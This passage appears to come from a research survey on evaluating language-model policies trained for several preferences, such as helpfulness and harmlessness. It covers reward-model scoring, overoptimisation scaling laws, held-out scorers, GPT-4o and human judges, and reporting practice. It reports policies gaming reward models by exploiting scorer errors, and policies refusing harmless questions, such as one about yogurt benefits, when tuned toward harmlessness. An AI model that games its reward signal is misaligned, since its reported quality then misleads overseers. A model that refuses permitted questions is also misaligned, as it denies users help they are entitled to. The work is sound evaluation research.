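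Reward models also give repeatable scores. Another team can score the same answers a year later and get the same numbers, while a new group of raters would have different preferences. When preferences conflict, the most useful feature is probably the separate score for each objective, because an evaluator can change the weights without rescoring the answers.

Separate scores can also reveal problems that a single verdict would hide. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, GenARM, which Rezk and colleagues also tested, had the second-largest hypervolume (99.3, against 113.4 for PARM) but the lowest mean inner product (0.80, against 2.59 for PARM). GenARM could produce a wide range of trade-offs, but they often didn't match the specified direction.

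Lin and colleagues describe using their reward models "as oracles", that is, as sources whose answers count as correct. This is reasonable in a simulation where the scorer defines the preferences, as in Bohne and colleagues' film reviews, but a reward model only approximates people's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues added humour as an objective and used prompts and answers from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which has no humour labels. The humour scorer therefore probably labelled the training examples as well as grading the results.

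### Grading with the training scorer

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, explicitly graded policies with the same models they had used to train them. (They are a different team from the Li and colleagues who counted conflicting pairs.) Their method, GAPO, calculates how the policy's weights should change to improve each objective, rescales these changes, and combines them into an update that should improve all objectives at once. They trained Mistral 7B with two models from the Safe RLHF project, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. The table gives some of their results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, with harmlessness measured as negative cost.

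| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 2.33 | 1.78 | 2.06 |
| PPO for helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | −1.12 |
| PPO for harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 2.92 |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 3.42 |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 7.70 |

Li and colleagues defend the reuse on the grounds that it ensures "consistency and comparability". This is a good argument if the question is which algorithm optimises two given scores best. GAPO's task was to raise both scores, and a different scorer would partly measure something else. The training scores can also expose some failures. The policy trained only for harmlessness refuses most prompts, and its helpfulness score of −7.21 makes that obvious. (Its average doesn't, since 2.92 is higher than the original policy's 2.06.)

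The argument fails when the evaluator wants to know whether the answers got better. Suppose a reward model gives 1.5 extra points to any answer about wine stains that warns against hot water, because careful answers in its training data often contained such warnings. At first, 10% of the policy's answers include the warning. These answers score higher than equally good answers without it, so training makes them more common, until 90% include it. If the evaluator scores the new answers with the same reward model, the average rises by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 points, even if the warning helps nobody. Answers that the model underrates don't balance this out, because training makes them rarer.

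Grading an answer with the same reward model that selected it tends to overstate its quality, even if the model has no systematic bias. Suppose an answer's score is its true quality plus an independent random error, and quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the model picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers, that answer's expected score is 2.5 points above average, but its expected quality is only 1.25 points above average. The other half of the apparent gain is error, because picking the highest score favors answers with positive errors.

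An algorithm that searches harder for high scores will probably find more overrated answers and so gain more from these errors, which would bias comparisons between methods. In an extreme case, the scores can show a huge improvement while the text gets slightly worse, as Rezk and colleagues' near-100% self-judged win rates illustrate. Comparisons are especially risky when only some of the methods used the scorer in training.

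### How far optimisation can go

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, is the classic measurement of this effect. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, because having people judge every policy would have been too expensive. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on the gold model's labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

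They measured how far a policy had moved by $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ selection, the gold score's improvement fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning it fitted $R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early improvement, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. Both depend on the proxy, and larger proxies generally withstood more optimisation.

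Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$ selection. The KL divergence is $\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$, and $d$ is its square root, so choosing the best of 16 answers gives a $d$ of about 1.35 and a gold improvement of 0.90. The improvement peaks at 1.00 when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which takes about 148 answers. With 22,000 answers, $d$ is 3 and the improvement falls to 0.75. The proxy score would still be higher for the answer chosen from 22,000, so an evaluator who looked only at proxy scores wouldn't know that the gold improvement had fallen.

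DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it has a similar problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that models trained with DPO and related methods also got worse after moving too far from the reference model, often before one full pass through the training data. Tang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also saw win rates rise and then fall.

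For real users, an evaluator has no gold model, only imperfect substitutes, each with errors of its own.

### Held-out scorers

The most direct substitute is a held-out scorer, a reward model that was not used to train, guide or select the responses. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used one in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. Their method, MAESTRO, trains one policy to follow instructions such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Other methods draw these weights from a fixed distribution during training, while MAESTRO uses an *adversarial preference distribution*, which shifts towards the weights that the current policy performs worst on.

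Lee and colleagues first graded all the methods with the reward models used in training, and MAESTRO generally had the best or nearly the best trade-offs. They then rescored the same answers with two held-out reward models, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness, so any change in the ranking had to come from the change of reward models.

MAESTRO stayed ahead on both datasets, but Rewards-in-Context (RiC) fell far behind. RiC puts target scores in the prompt and trains the policy on answers that achieved them. Lee and colleagues conclude that RiC had fitted the particular reward models used in training instead of the objectives behind them. That seems plausible, though RiC was already weak before the switch. On BeaverTails, its hypervolume under those reward models was 6.6, the lowest of five methods, compared with 10.6 for MAESTRO.

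The test also exposed a fault in one of the training scorers. When the weights strongly favoured harmlessness, policies refused even to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" The original harmlessness model rewarded these refusals, while the held-out model penalised them. This affected every method on Anthropic's data, so the original scores could have ranked the methods correctly while rewarding the same bad behaviour in all of them. Lee and colleagues treat BeaverTails as the cleaner comparison because its prompts are harmful and refusing them is correct. That is reasonable for comparing methods, but the prompts about harmless subjects revealed more about the scorer.

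This kind of fault can also exaggerate how much preferences conflict. Lee and colleagues measured how often their helpfulness and harmlessness models ranked two answers in the same order, using a policy trained for neither objective. On Anthropic's prompts, the order was the same for only 26% of pairs, well below the 50% expected by chance. Some of this conflict is real, but if the harmlessness model rewards refusing a question about yogurt, the two models will also rank those answers differently, although hardly any user would want the refusal. A method that appears to balance two preferences could then be balancing one preference against a scoring mistake.

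#### Why two scorers can share an error

A held-out scorer works best if its errors are unrelated to those of the training scorer. In the best-of-16 example, a second reward model with independent errors would score the chosen answer 1.25 points above average, which is correct. If the two models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, the second model would score it 2.0 points above average, removing only 0.5 points of the training scorer's 1.25-point exaggeration.

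Two reward models trained on similar data are likely to make correlated errors. If careful answers in a dataset tend to warn against hot water, every model trained on that dataset can learn to reward the warning. Separate datasets can have the same problem if their raters followed similar instructions, or if one language model wrote the answers or labels for both. A shared base model adds the family bias that *RewardBench 2* found.

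Even a scorer that had no role in training a policy can share the policy's errors. A policy trained with DPO on the stain data can learn from the preference pairs that hot-water warnings win, and a reward model trained on the same pairs would then give those warnings high scores. To find a more independent scorer, an evaluator should look for one built with different raters, prompts and base models, then check how often the two scorers disagree. The evaluator can read the answers they disagree on to see which scorer is wrong. Agreement is harder to interpret, since both scorers may be right or may share an error.

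### General models, classifiers and people

A general language model can judge answers by written criteria without having learned from the same preference data. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare their policies with the one they started from. Their reward and cost models had given almost equal average scores to two versions of GAPO that rescale the objectives' updates differently (7.70 and 7.24 on PKU-SafeRLHF, and 11.19 and 11.23 on Anthropic's data), but GPT-4o clearly preferred the first version.

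This doesn't prove that the original scorers missed a real difference, because both the judge and the prompts changed. GPT-4o judged helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and harmlessness on 83 prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers. With so few prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 9 points for helpfulness and 11 for harmlessness. Judging the original answers with GPT-4o would have separated the effect of the judge from that of the prompts, as Lee and colleagues' rescoring did.

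Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025) compared more kinds of judge in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*. Their method trains one copy of a policy to be helpful and another, with the labels swapped, to be unhelpful. Subtracting the second copy's weights from the first gives a *preference vector* for helpfulness. They made a harmlessness vector the same way. A developer can add both vectors to the original policy and adjust the strength of each without further training.

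The judges were a reward model for helpfulness, a cost model for harmlessness, GPT-4o, and Perspective API, a Google service that estimates how toxic a text is. GPT-4o also rated, from 0 to 1, how likely each policy was to refuse 817 harmless factual questions. The table shows results for policies built from Llama 3.1 8B. Rewarded Soups averages the weights of two PPO-trained policies, one for each objective. BFPO and DPO-safe-first are two ways of combining helpfulness and safety labels for DPO.

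| Policy | Helpfulness, reward model | Helpfulness, GPT-4o | Harmlessness, cost model | Harmlessness, GPT-4o | Toxicity, Perspective | Refusal rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 6.09 | 3.25 | 8.04 | 0.047 | 0.10 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.81 | 5.81 | 5.57 | 8.60 | 0.066 | 0.19 |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.94 | 5.44 | 8.44 | 0.069 | 0.21 |
| BFPO | 0.74 | 5.42 | −1.59 | 5.94 | 0.051 | 0.07 |
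| DPO-safe-first | 0.72 | 5.60 | −0.45 | 6.53 | 0.046 | 0.07 |

The cost model and GPT-4o rank all five policies identically on harmlessness. The reward model and GPT-4o both rank preference vectors first on helpfulness, here and with two other base models, but their rankings of the other policies differ. With Llama 3.2 3B, for example, Rewarded Soups ranked last under the reward model and second under GPT-4o.

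Perspective rates Rewarded Soups and Safe RLHF as the most toxic of the five methods, although the cost model and GPT-4o rate them as the most harmless. With Mistral 7B, it rates the same two methods as the least toxic. All its ratings are between 0.043 and 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1, so these differences may not mean much. Toxicity is also only one kind of harm. One of PARM's test prompts is a request for a guide to insurance fraud, and a polite guide could have very low toxicity.

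A classifier for a single attribute is most useful when the evaluator needs to know exactly that attribute, and the refusal ratings are a good example. Liang and colleagues also made preference vectors with PPO instead of DPO. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the helpfulness score from 2.00 to 2.47 and the harmlessness score from 3.25 to 5.93, but the refusal rating on harmless questions also rose, from 0.10 to 0.70. Neither score reflected this increase, perhaps because safety datasets contain many prompts that deserve a refusal.

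Sometimes the best classifier is a simple measurement rather than a model. An evaluator can count words to check whether a policy writes shorter answers for the dinner host. The count doesn't measure whether those answers are good, but a reward model can't bias it.

#### What people preferred

Liang and colleagues also asked volunteers to rank the answers from four of the methods, without telling them which method produced which. Each ranking counts as a set of pairwise wins, so the answer ranked second beats two of the other three, for a win rate of two thirds.

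| Policy | Helpfulness win rate | Harmlessness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Preference vectors | 77.5% | 52.2% |
| BFPO | 52.3% | 34.1% |
| Rewarded Soups | 38.4% | 58.6% |
| Safe RLHF | 31.8% | 55.0% |

Liang and colleagues say that these results mostly match GPT-4o's. The two agree on which method was most helpful overall and on BFPO's weakness on harmlessness. But the volunteers considered BFPO much more helpful than Rewarded Soups, while GPT-4o rated it less helpful with all three base models. Refusals may explain some of this difference, since BFPO had the lower refusal rating. Liang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tended to favour complete answers, while people cared more about whether the first sentence addressed the question. People also disliked very terse answers, such as "Auckland" in reply to a question about a city, more than GPT-4o did.

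When grading each answer, GPT-4o was also given a reference answer that it had written itself. This could have favored answers in a style similar to its own. Using a different model to write the references, or leaving them out, would show how much this mattered.

Human judgments have limits too. The volunteers were computer science and engineering students with research experience in machine learning or language processing. There were about 50 questions for each quality, so the gap between preference vectors and Rewarded Soups on harmlessness could easily be due to chance. The volunteers also saw some answers with the endings cut off.

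The volunteers ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and none judged answers on behalf of a user with particular preference weights. The results therefore don't show whether a policy gives the dinner host and the owner of the week-old stain the answers they want. Li and colleagues say their field has no widely used evaluation of how well responses match the weights a user has chosen. A simple human test could have each rater state a preference, then compare an answer written for that preference with one written for the opposite preference, without knowing which was which.

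### What to report

A published score should come with the exact name and version of the reward model and a description of its training data, because readers can't tell from an objective's name alone what the model rewards. In Lee and colleagues' study, the "humour" score came from a classifier that rewards brief, casual replies over long explanations, so the instructions to the policy described humour as keeping it "brief and casual". A reader who knew only that the humour score had gone up might think the replies contained more jokes.

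The report should also list everything the scorer did before the evaluation. It may have provided rewards during training, labelled preference pairs, guided decoding or picked the best of several answers. It could also have influenced the choice of hyperparameters or when to stop training. Any of these can favour answers that the scorer scores too highly. If one method used the scorer in any of these ways and its competitors didn't, the comparison needs a second scorer.

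Decoding settings should include the temperature, the number of answers per prompt and the maximum length. Lee and colleagues limited answers to 128 tokens, while Lin and colleagues allowed 1,024 in one experiment and 2,048 in another. A 128-token limit would cut more than half of a 250-word answer about wine stains, so the test would be unfair to users who want detail.

For conflicting preferences, the report should give each objective's score in every direction tested. Lee and colleagues also highlight the weighted score in the worst direction and the gap between the best and worst directions. The gap alone can be misleading. On BeaverTails, the Panacea method had a smaller gap than Bone Soups (1.25 versus 2.00) but a lower score in its worst direction (0.32 versus 0.41). A policy that ignored the user's weights could also have a small gap.

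Response lengths belong beside these scores, also for each direction. If a policy's helpfulness score rises by half a point while its answers double in length, readers can judge whether the extra text is worthwhile, which it probably isn't for the host. If the lengths are the same in every direction, a policy described as adapting to a preference for brevity isn't doing so.

Finally, people should read some of the answers. If 5% of a policy's answers have a particular fault, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one faulty answer. The sample should cover each direction, because a fault such as refusing to discuss yogurt may appear only when harmlessness has most of the weight. Readers should also read a separate batch of the highest-scoring answers, since answers that the scorer overrates will tend to be among them.
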